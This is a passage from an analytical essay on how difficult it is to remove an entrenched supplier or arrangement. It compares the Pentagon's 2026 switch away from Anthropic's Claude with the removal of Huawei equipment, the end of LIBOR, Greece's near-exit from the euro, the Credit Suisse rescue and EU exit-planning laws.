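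Michael was more confident. MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit* reports that he expected "minimal" disruption because the department had already started using OpenAI's models and the workflows were very similar. The department was also asking 25 of its "power users" to test rival models, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). By 1 May it had agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026).

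On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved, including all the Maven work "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the president's order and 33 days after the 180-day limit had passed, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

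The BBC had asked about Claude after several people told it that the department still used the model widely. In its report, republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, people familiar with the matter said that Claude was still in use the week before, helping with research, intelligence and military operations against Iran. Some of that use could have been the last 10% of the work. The reported use is harder to reconcile with Michael's statement about Maven, since the BBC's sources described Claude as part of that platform, although they did not say that all the recent use went through it.

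The 90% figure also needs a definition. If the Pentagon had 100 systems that used Claude and changed 90 of them, the remaining ten might still have handled half of all requests. Use after the deadline does not prove that anyone broke the rules, because the chief information officer could grant exemptions.

Michael's later comments were narrower than the October announcement. When an interviewer asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied that it was not using Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the things that Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This leaves open whether the Pentagon was using Claude for anything else.

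If the October announcement is right, the whole removal took just over seven months, much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders forecast for certification alone. He may have been too pessimistic, or the department may have sped up its checks or moved some work to systems that already had approval. Whether his forecast applies to another case may depend on whether the buyer can change the certification rules.

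The claim that disruption was "minimal" is harder to assess. The military continued to fight in Iran during the change, and Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. But other staff went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel, and developers lost tools they used every day. Michael had reason to present the change as a success because he led the negotiations with Anthropic, while several of the critics preferred Claude and so had reason to emphasise its loss. Comparing how much work the same teams completed before and after the change would give better evidence than either side's impressions.

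A finishing date also doesn't account for anything the department lost permanently. In an October court filing, 17 former national security officials pointed to the department's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their argument that excluding Anthropic could make the country less safe. If they are right, the Pentagon is still worse off because of the change, even though it has finished making it.

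O'Brien and Toropin report that Lockheed Martin, a large weapons manufacturer, expected minimal effects because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Michael said in September that the Pentagon's reliance on one model had been a mistake regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic. He wanted several suppliers because the lead in AI changes so often.

The claim that the Pentagon could not remove Claude within six months was therefore roughly correct, but if the department's account is accurate, eight months was enough. Nobody can complete the test without knowing what the department spent and lost in the switch, including any intelligence that analysts missed while learning to use the new models.

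### Huawei's equipment takes years to remove

CBS News notes in its report on Anthropic that the United States had already restricted the Chinese supplier Huawei in a similar way. American officials feared that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on or disrupt phone networks, though the company denies that it is a security risk. A technician can install a different AI model from a desk, but a crew has to visit each mast to replace its radios, and customers expect their phones to keep working in the meantime.

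Large American phone companies had mostly avoided Huawei, so the burden fell on small rural carriers that had bought its equipment because it was cheap. A 2020 law set up a programme to pay them for replacing equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, and Congress provided $1.9 billion for it. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, put the eligible costs at $4.98 billion, or about $40 million for each of the 126 applications it had approved.

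The money covered only about 38% of those costs. A carrier that runs out of funds halfway may have to operate two sets of equipment at once, and some carriers warned that they might have to leave the programme or shut down parts of their networks. That could have left people in remote areas without their only mobile service. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the FCC scheduled an auction of radio frequencies for June 2026 to help repay it. Carriers were supposed to finish within a year of their first payment, but the FCC gave many extensions, some into 2026.

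Replacing the equipment costs about $15 per American in total, which the federal government could easily afford. For a small carrier without help, the decision to install Huawei's equipment was close to irreversible. Politics explains the four years between the law and full funding better than a lack of money or of other suppliers does.

Britain first tried to limit Huawei without removing it. In January 2020 the government barred the company from the *core*, the central part of a network that directs calls and data, and capped its share of the rest. Then American sanctions cut Huawei off from some of its chip suppliers, and British security officials decided they could no longer be confident about its future products. In July the government banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It expected the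 restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

The day before that announcement, Philip Jansen, the head of BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, told the BBC that nobody could remove Huawei from the whole British telecoms system within ten years. He said that for 5G alone, BT would ideally want seven years and could probably manage in five, but that a much faster removal might cut customers off. The government gave operators nearly seven and a half years. Jansen had an interest in asking for plenty of time, so the long deadline does not prove that BT needed that long. His claim about the whole system remains untested, because the order did not require operators to remove Huawei from every older mobile and fixed-line network.

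The delay was partly because early 5G equipment had to work closely with the 4G equipment on the same mast, and in practice both usually came from the same supplier. An operator that wanted to replace Huawei's 5G radios often had to replace working 4G radios as well. Removing Huawei from the core also took longer than planned. The government moved that deadline from January to December 2023, and BT still missed it for some older services.

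Germany acted later, although it relied on Huawei more. The consultancy Strand Consult estimated in 2022 that Huawei supplied 59% of the radio equipment in Germany's 5G networks. In July 2024 the government agreed with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica that they would remove Chinese components from the core by the end of 2026. They must also replace the Chinese software that manages the rest of the network by the end of 2029, but many of Huawei's antennas can stay. German officials have since discussed paying for a wider replacement, which might cost over €2 billion. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making removal compulsory across the European Union and giving mobile networks three years to comply.

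| | **Start** | **Deadline** | **What has to go** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude, United States** | February 2026 | About six months | All use by the Pentagon, apart from exemptions |
| **Huawei, United States** | 2020 | A year from first payment, with extensions | All Huawei equipment in networks that take the money |
| **Huawei, Britain** | July 2020 | End of 2027 | All Huawei equipment in 5G networks |
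| **Huawei, Germany** | July 2024 | End of 2026 for the core, end of 2029 for the rest | Core components and management software |

Comparing countries by speed alone is misleading because, as the last column shows, they differ widely in how much equipment must be removed. Germany could meet its deadlines and still have Huawei antennas on its masts, while a rural American carrier has to replace all its Huawei equipment.

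### Changing supplier without giving up the technology

In both cases, the buyers substituted other suppliers, so soldiers still use AI and customers still use mobile phones. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI and other companies, and phone companies replaced Huawei's equipment with products from firms such as Ericsson and Nokia.

The Pentagon seems to have become more reliant on AI while removing Claude. It went from one supplier on its classified networks to agreements with seven. One official told Vincent that staff now had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office, partly to make them learn the skill. That rule makes it easier to change models, because staff get used to working with AI in general, but it also gives them less practice working without it.

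Exit would mean doing the same intelligence work without a language model, or doing less of it. Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day in Iran, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. Suppose ten analysts can check 1,000 reports a day with any of three AI models, but only 100 without one. Replacing one model with another might slow them down for a month. If the military gave up all three, it would need 90 more analysts or could check only a tenth of the reports.

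A government could make the second choice by deciding to strike fewer targets and examine each more carefully. It would then need fewer analysts than this calculation suggests. Whether it can remove the supplier depends partly on how much of the present work people insist on continuing.

Governments may also be more likely to ban a supplier when they know others can replace it. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, three rival models were already running on its unclassified systems. Britain had Ericsson and Nokia as alternatives to Huawei. If officials mostly leave irreplaceable suppliers alone, successful removals will make suppliers in general look easier to replace than they are. To correct for this, we would need to count the times a government wanted to remove a supplier but decided it couldn't, and those decisions rarely produce a public order.

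The two cases still count strongly against the common claim that a supplier is too deeply embedded to remove. Claude was deeply embedded in a military at war, and by the department's account it was gone in just over seven months. Huawei supplied whole networks, and replacing it has been slow and expensive, but no country has had to shut down its phone service to do it. Anyone who says a particular supplier can't be removed should explain why its rivals could not do the job, or why the users could not survive the change.

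The Claude and Huawei cases are much weaker evidence against the claim that a whole class of technology can't be removed. Ericsson's factories make it easier to replace Huawei, but they don't make it easier to do without mobile networks. Rival suppliers also give users a reason to feel safe, and a Pentagon with seven AI suppliers may see little need to maintain a way of working without AI.

These cases also don't show that exit is impossible. The military had used Claude on classified networks for less than two years, so most of its analysts must have done similar work without it. The staff who went back to Excel could still do at least some of their old tasks. If a government had banned all language models from the Pentagon in 2026, staff could have returned to methods they still remembered, but that might no longer be possible by 2046.

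## Leaving a financial arrangement: LIBOR, the euro and Credit Suisse

Hegseth could order his own department to stop using Claude, but nobody can order every lender, borrower and saver to rewrite a contract or leave their money where it is. People often depend on a financial arrangement because they have made promises that refer to it, because they expect others to stay in it, or because they would lose money if someone else collapsed. Even so, regulators have retired LIBOR, an interest rate once used in contracts worldwide. Greece came close to leaving the euro in 2015 but stayed. In 2023, Switzerland had a plan ready for the failing bank Credit Suisse but chose not to use it.

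### LIBOR and the contracts that mentioned it

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a family of 35 interest rates in five currencies. Every working day, a panel of banks estimated what each would have to pay to borrow from other banks. An administrator threw out the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. A bank might then charge a business "three-month LIBOR plus 2%" on a loan. Contracts worth an estimated $400 trillion once referred to LIBOR, according to *The end of LIBOR* (2024) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator that oversaw the rate.

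The $400 trillion is the total on which people calculated interest, and it is much more than they could have lost. But even if LIBOR had been only 0.01 percentage points too high in all these contracts for a year, one side would have overpaid the other by $40 billion. Many firms were on both sides, though, and would have gained about as much as they lost.

LIBOR was also faulty. In 2012 British and American regulators fined Barclays for giving false estimates, sometimes to help its own traders and sometimes to make the bank look healthier during the 2008 financial crisis. Fines for other banks followed. In 2013 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) set up a group of public authorities to move the world towards sounder benchmarks, according to the FSB's *Final Reflections on the LIBOR Transition* (2023).

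Honest estimates would not have fixed LIBOR, because banks had largely stopped making the loans it was meant to measure. The FCA noted this in 2017, when its chief executive, Andrew Bailey, said in a July speech that for one of the rates about a dozen banks had made only 15 relevant transactions in all of 2016. The scandal gave regulators a reason to act, but countless contracts still depended on a rate published every morning. The end of LIBOR is therefore a test of whether people can remove something widely relied on, even when it works badly.

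It was very hard for a single user to leave LIBOR. Suppose a company borrows £10 million at a rate that follows LIBOR. To protect itself, it signs a second contract with another bank, which pays it interest at LIBOR in return for a fixed sum. The two LIBOR payments cancel out. If the company persuades its lender to use a different rate, the payments no longer cancel out, and the company loses £50,000 a year for each half a percentage point that LIBOR falls against the new rate. It needs to change both contracts at once, but the bank in the second contract has hedges with other banks that also follow LIBOR, so the coordination barrier extends from one contract to the next.

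Some banks on the LIBOR panel wanted to stop submitting estimates, because they gained little from doing so and risked being sued. If enough of them had stopped, LIBOR would have disappeared before its users were ready. Bailey therefore persuaded the banks to stay until the end of 2021 and announced that the FCA would not persuade or compel them after that. Regulators had to keep LIBOR running so that people could leave it, and the announcement gave everyone a deadline.

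#### How the transition worked

Each currency area chose a replacement based on actual overnight loans. These "risk-free rates" are usually lower than LIBOR, because lending overnight is safer than lending to a bank for three months. Putting the new rate in an old contract would have reduced the borrower's payments at the lender's expense, so the industry added a fixed amount equal to the median gap between the two rates over the previous five years. For three-month dollar LIBOR this was about 0.26 percentage points, or $260,000 a year on a loan of $100 million. Neither side could then expect to gain much from the change, so neither had much reason to rush or delay it.

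The industry then had to add the new rate to millions of old contracts. In 2020 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, published a standard fallback clause that named the rate to use if LIBOR ended. Any firm could sign a protocol that added the clause to its existing contracts with every other firm that signed. Signing first was safe because it changed nothing until another firm signed, as with the conditional contract in the earlier three-sector example. More than 15,000 firms eventually signed. When the last dollar panel ended in June 2023, the clause moved most derivatives traded directly between firms onto the new rates, according to FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel*. The major clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of many other trades, had already converted theirs.

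Supervisors also kept the problem from growing by telling firms to stop using LIBOR in new contracts by the end of 2021. The main dollar rates continued for another 18 months, but only so that old contracts could mature, as Mondo Visione's *FSB statement to support preparations for LIBOR cessation* (2021) explains. The FSB still advised firms to change their old contracts themselves, because this gave them more control over the result.

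Bonds were harder to change. Many had a fallback clause suited to short outages, which applied the last available rate until LIBOR came back. If LIBOR never came back, the clause would freeze the rate for the rest of the bond's life. Three-month dollar LIBOR was about 0.2% at the end of 2021 and 5.5% in June 2023, so a frozen rate could have greatly favored either the issuer or the investors, depending on the date. Whoever expected to gain had a reason to refuse a change, and changing many of the bonds required the consent of every holder.

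US and British lawmakers dealt with these contracts differently. In March 2022 the US Congress passed a law that put the new rate, plus the fixed amount, into contracts that had no workable fallback. It also protected people from lawsuits over using the new rate. In Britain, Parliament let the FCA make LIBOR's administrator publish a "synthetic" rate under the old name, calculated from the replacement rate plus the fixed amount, so the wording of contracts could stay the same.

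Firms could have relied on synthetic LIBOR indefinitely, since those whose contracts still worked had little reason to renegotiate them. To prevent this, the FCA set end dates: the end of 2022 for the yen rates, March 2024 for the last sterling rate and September 2024 for the last dollar rates, according to FX News Group's *FCA to require IBA to publish 3-month synthetic sterling LIBOR setting*. ICMA's *The cessation of synthetic US dollar LIBOR* reports that, as the final date approached, the FCA confirmed it would not compel the administrator to continue. The last three rates were published for the final time on 30 September 2024.

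The FSB (2022) reported no significant market disruption after most of the LIBOR panels closed at the end of 2021. It credited the firms that had prepared and the regulators and industry bodies that had kept pressing them. A reliable total for what the transition cost in lawyers, software and renegotiation is hard to find.

Removing LIBOR took seven years from Bailey's speech. In 2017 it was roughly true that no borrower acting alone could stop using LIBOR at a reasonable cost, but it was still possible to get rid of LIBOR altogether. Users replaced it with another kind of benchmark rather than doing without one. Some lenders even wanted replacements that, like LIBOR, included the risk of lending to banks, but the FCA opposed these because they could have repeated LIBOR's weaknesses.

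### Why leaving the euro is different

Seven years' notice helped LIBOR's users prepare, but the economist Barry Eichengreen argued that notice would be disastrous for a country that wanted to leave the euro. In *The Breakup of the Euro Area* (2007), he imagined a country such as Italy or Portugal bringing back its old currency so that it could devalue it and make its exports cheaper.

He thought the economic barriers were weaker than most people assumed. Workers might demand higher wages to make up for higher prices, which would cancel the gain from a cheaper currency, and investors might charge the government more to borrow. But a government could reassure investors by reforming its budget rules. Devaluation might even solve a coordination problem. If each trade union would accept a lower real wage only if the others did too, devaluation would lower all their real wages at once, much as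 moving the clocks forward gets everyone up an hour earlier.

The political barriers looked more serious to him. European treaties set out no way to leave the euro, and a country that left might lose its influence over other European decisions. He acknowledged that losing influence would deter only governments that cared about it.

A country leaving the euro would also face technical barriers. Its parliament could pass a law converting wages, mortgages, bank deposits and government debt into the new currency, but programmers would have to rewrite software, and technicians would have to adapt every cash machine and car park barrier. Courts in other countries might refuse to apply the law to debts contracted there. All of this would take months of planning and public debate, so savers would know about the change in advance.

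Suppose a saver has €10,000 in an Italian bank and expects a new lira to lose 30% of its value. Moving the money to a German bank costs €20, while leaving it in Italy would lose €3,000 if the country left the euro. The transfer is therefore worthwhile if the saver thinks the chance of an exit is above about 0.7%. Millions of savers could empty the banks this way even if nearly all expected Italy to keep the euro. Joining the euro created no such incentive, because the founding countries fixed their exchange rates in advance and nobody could gain by moving money early.

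Eichengreen gave two different verdicts on this argument. In his academic paper, the technical obstacles were serious but "surmountable", and the political ones mattered most. In a column for a wider audience, VoxEU's *Eurozone breakup would trigger the mother of all financial crises*, he dismissed the economic and political obstacles and called the procedural one "insurmountable". He wrote that joining the euro was "effectively irreversible" because any serious discussion of leaving would end before the euro was abandoned. The column became famous, but the paper's weaker claim is easier to defend. Equipment such as a car park barrier is not hard to adapt, but people depend on their banks while engineers make the changes.

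#### The critics

J.J. Rosa, writing on the blog jjrosa (2015), considered the argument preposterous. He pointed to the many countries that had promised fixed exchange rates and later abandoned them. But most of those countries still had their own currencies, which made leaving easier. Argentina already had pesos in circulation when it ended their link to the dollar in the winter of 2001–02, while a country leaving the euro would first have to create a currency.

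Countries have also split a shared currency quickly. The Czech Republic and Slovakia did so within a week of announcing the split in February 1993, partly by sticking stamps on old banknotes. Eichengreen replied to such examples that banking used to be simpler. When the Soviet rouble broke up, governments could seal their borders and limit the movement of money, but he believed that European single market rules prohibited such exchange controls.

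The economist Paul Krugman at first accepted Eichengreen's argument but changed his mind in 2010, in a column that Rosa quotes. He pointed out that fear of a bank run is a reason not to plan an exit only until the run happens. If leaving would cost a country 100, including 60 from the bank run, a country already in a run would lose only another 40 by leaving. Krugman thought something like this had happened in Argentina, though its economy still shrank by about 11% in 2002 before recovering strongly.

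Social Europe's *Moving On From The Euro* calls the currency a costly failure but says it is hard to disagree with Eichengreen that an expected breakup would cause a crisis. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS estimated that a weak country would lose about €9,500 to €11,500 per person in the first year after leaving the euro. That estimate assumed that banking and trade would both collapse, so it depends heavily on whether Eichengreen was right.

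#### What happened in Greece

Greeks began withdrawing more money from their banks in December 2014, when the left-wing party Syriza looked likely to win an approaching election. Syriza won in January, promising to end spending cuts and keep the euro. The European Central Bank (ECB) let Greek banks borrow more and more emergency cash while the new government negotiated with its creditors. In late June the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, called a referendum on the creditors' terms. On 28 June the ECB kept its limit on emergency lending where it had been two days earlier (Proto Thema, *ECB maintains ELA funding, doesn't raise ceiling*, 2015). That left the banks without enough cash for panicked savers, so the government closed them and restricted transfers abroad (Smith, *Greece shutters its banks after the ECB turns off the taps*, 2015).

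That week, Eichengreen reviewed his prediction in The Conversation's *Path to Grexit tragedy paved by political incompetence*. He stood by the economics, arguing that the bank run had been only a "jog" until the referendum made an exit a real possibility. He said his mistake was to underestimate the incompetence of politicians, especially the creditors, who had refused to reduce Greece's debts.

Eichengreen gave up on his prediction too early. On 5 July, 61% of Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms, but eight days later Tsipras accepted a similar deal and Greece kept the euro. Otero-Iglesias, in *The Grexit Summer*, judged that Greece had come very close to leaving. No country has left since, so Eichengreen's original forecast, that an exit was unlikely within ten years of 2007, was right.

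The crisis supports part of Eichengreen's argument. Savers withdrew €7.7 billion in June, about 6% of all deposits, according to EUobserver's *Greek bank deposits fall despite cash controls*. Withdrawals fell to €1.4 billion in July, after the controls came in. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Bank Holidays & Fund Suspensions*, people could take out only €60 a day but could still pay by card within Greece, and deposits stabilised from August. Greece kept some controls until 2019 without leaving the single market. A government could therefore close the banks first and change the currency later, an option he had thought much less available in modern Europe.

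Events did not support Krugman's argument well either. By July the bank run had already happened, which should have made leaving cheaper, yet Greece stayed. One reason may be that the damage from a bank run is partly reversible. If Greece stayed, the ECB could lend to its banks again and the crisis would ease. If that recovered 40 of the 60 that the run had cost in the earlier example, leaving would still cost 80, because Greece would give up those 40 and pay another 40.

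The more basic problem with using Greece as a test is that its government did not want to leave. Most Greeks told pollsters that they wanted to keep the euro, and Syriza had promised to do so. Some of the pressure to leave came from the German finance ministry, which suggested that Greece could take a "time-out" from the euro for at least five years. The Greek case shows that the threat of an exit can help to close a country's banks within days, but not whether a government determined to leave, with new banknotes printed and capital controls ready, could get through the following months.

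### Credit Suisse had an exit route

Because banks depend on each other, governments were afraid to let a large one fail, and in 2008 many governments used public money to keep banks open. Afterwards, regulators required the largest banks to help prepare *resolution* plans, which would let the authorities take over a failing bank without stopping its essential services or charging taxpayers for its losses.

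The main tool in such a plan is a *bail-in*. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 80 to depositors and 15 to bondholders, which leaves 5 for its shareholders. If it loses 8, the shareholders lose their 5 and the bondholders lose 3. The authorities then turn the remaining 12 of bond debt into shares. The bank now has assets of 92, deposits of 80 and capital of 12, and it can reopen with its former bondholders as its owners.

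The authorities had plenty of time to prepare one of these plans for Credit Suisse. In October 2022, after years of trouble at the bank, clients withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs (CHF) a day, according to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). At that rate, its CHF 230 billion of easily sold assets would have lasted about 15 days. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had already begun working with foreign regulators that summer. The withdrawals slowed, then increased again in March 2023, after an American bank failed and a large Credit Suisse shareholder ruled out investing more. By Sunday 19 March, the bank could not continue alone.

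A resolution was ready that day. The authorities had also considered nationalising Credit Suisse but rejected the idea early on. They chose a merger with its larger rival, UBS.

| | **Merger with UBS (chosen)** | **Resolution (ready but not used)** |
|---|---|---|
| **Shareholders** | Received CHF 3 billion in UBS shares | Would have lost everything |
| **Holders of the riskiest bonds** | Lost about CHF 16 billion | Would have lost the same |
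| **Holders of other bail-in bonds** | Kept their bonds | Would have received shares in exchange for their bonds |
| **New public support** | Up to CHF 200 billion in loans, and a CHF 9 billion guarantee against losses | Up to CHF 100 billion in loans |
| **New owners** | UBS and its shareholders | The former bondholders |

Resolution would have left Credit Suisse with capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times what a large bank normally holds. The Swiss authorities doubted that this would be enough, because clients had lost confidence in the bank and even a well-capitalized bank can run out of cash. They also feared that imposing losses on more than CHF 50 billion of bonds could frighten investors in other banks, a week after several American banks had failed. With a takeover by UBS, Credit Suisse could open on Monday morning backed by a bank that clients already trusted.

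The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, gave another reason. She did not want Switzerland to experiment by becoming the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). Her reluctance was understandable, but any country could say the same. If a bail-in of a global bank succeeded, every government would learn that the method works, but the first country to try it would take all the risk. Each government has a reason to wait for another to go first, so the plan could stay ready and unused for decades.

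Critics thought the Swiss had exaggerated the danger. Bailey, by then governor of the Bank of England, complained that they had not followed the "playbook" and had created "ambiguity" about whether authorities would ever resolve a big bank, according to China Daily (2023). The 13 large investors the FSB's reviewers interviewed had mostly expected a resolution and saw the bank's problems as specific to it. Most of the people a Swiss expert group consulted also thought a global crisis was much less likely than the Swiss central bank and finance ministry did.

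The FSB concluded from the episode that the resolution framework was sound, because it had given the Swiss a workable alternative. The FSB wrote the international standard for such plans, so it was partly judging its own work. However, according to its report, staff at the American securities regulator said that a bail-in would have raised legal problems, because Credit Suisse would have issued new shares to American investors and struggled to prepare the necessary disclosures over a weekend. FINMA and the foreign regulators believed they had a solution, but it was never tested.

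The merger kept Credit Suisse's services running, and UBS gave up the government guarantee in August 2023. But the merger also removed one of Switzerland's fallbacks, because no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy UBS, whose balance sheet is now about twice the size of the Swiss economy. If UBS fails, the government will probably have to choose between the plan it was afraid to use in 2023 and a very expensive rescue.

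Credit Suisse was failing, so its case differs from removing an arrangement that worked. But a government could have the same doubts about a plan for leaving a payment network or an AI supplier, and so be unwilling to use it. A plan may need to have worked somewhere before anyone will trust it in an emergency.

### Notice, leadership and holdouts

| | **Who led?** | **How much time was there?** | **Was a replacement ready?** | **Who could bind holdouts?** |
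|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LIBOR** | Regulators, with industry bodies | Seven years from the 2017 announcement | Yes, well before the end | The US Congress, and the FCA through synthetic LIBOR |
| **Greece and the euro** | Nobody with both the power and the wish to leave | About two weeks after the banks closed | No | The Greek parliament, but perhaps not over contracts under foreign law |
| **Credit Suisse** | The Swiss government, central bank and FINMA | Months to plan, a weekend to decide | Yes, two | FINMA in a resolution, or the government by emergency decree |

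These cases suggest that the value of advance notice depends on who would gain by moving first. Regulators could announce the end of LIBOR years ahead because the fixed addition to the new rates meant that neither side of a contract stood to gain or lose much. Leaving the euro would be intended to change the value of money, so an early announcement would give savers a reason to withdraw theirs. Officials can avoid this by planning in private and acting over a weekend, as the Swiss did with Credit Suisse. That is easier for one bank than for a national currency, because changing a currency would normally require a public debate.

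It also helps if the same authority can arrange the replacement and bind the people who refuse it. Regulators had most of this power over LIBOR, and legislatures supplied the rest in time. The Swiss government used an emergency decree to deprive both banks' shareholders of a vote on the merger. Such haste can cause legal trouble later. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that FINMA had lacked a sufficient legal basis for wiping out the CHF 16 billion of bonds, and FINMA appealed.

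Greece had the weakest position in every respect. Its parliament could have passed a currency law, but the ECB controlled the emergency cash, foreign courts might have rejected the law, and no new currency was ready to use. An exit might have been possible with a year of secret preparation, but a democratic government would have found that hard to arrange and even more difficult to keep secret.

### European rules that try to keep the exit open

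Patel reports in *FSB and FSOC Reflect on Post-LIBOR Transition Landscape* that, after LIBOR, the FSB advised keeping strong fallback clauses in contracts so that nobody would have to repeat the transition. Two European Union laws apply a similar idea to technology suppliers.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires a financial firm to have an exit plan that lets it leave a supplier without interrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving its customers a worse service. The firm has to test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. Its contract must also require the supplier to continue the service for an adequate period while the firm moves. This duty would help with a planned departure, but not if the supplier had gone bankrupt or a foreign government had ordered it to stop.

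The law does not require every firm to carry out a full move as a test, which would be expensive and could disrupt its customers. But the Credit Suisse case suggests that managers may not trust an untested plan.

The Data Act covers cloud services for customers of all kinds and has applied since September 2025. A supplier cannot demand more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave, and must then normally complete the switch within 30 days. If 30 days is technically impossible, the supplier can take up to seven months. From January 2027, suppliers cannot charge for switching. The customer can move to another supplier or bring the work back to its own computers.

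These rules reduce the cost of switching, which could make leaving profitable when it would otherwise lose money. They do less about the skills and software that tie a customer to one supplier. Suppose a bank would have to spend €1 million to move its data and €9 million to rebuild the programs that use the supplier's special tools. Abolishing every charge for moving the data would still leave the bank with 90% of the cost.

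Neither law guarantees that everyone can leave at once, but the Digital Operational Resilience Act does let supervisors organise such a departure by ordering financial firms, as a last resort, to suspend or end their use of a critical supplier. Before giving such an order, supervisors would need to know whether the firms' exit plans could all work in the same month. Firms already have to keep a register of their technology contracts, which records whether they have an exit plan and which alternative suppliers they have identified. Supervisors could use these registers to count how many banks plan to move to the same supplier, and then ask that supplier how many it could take.
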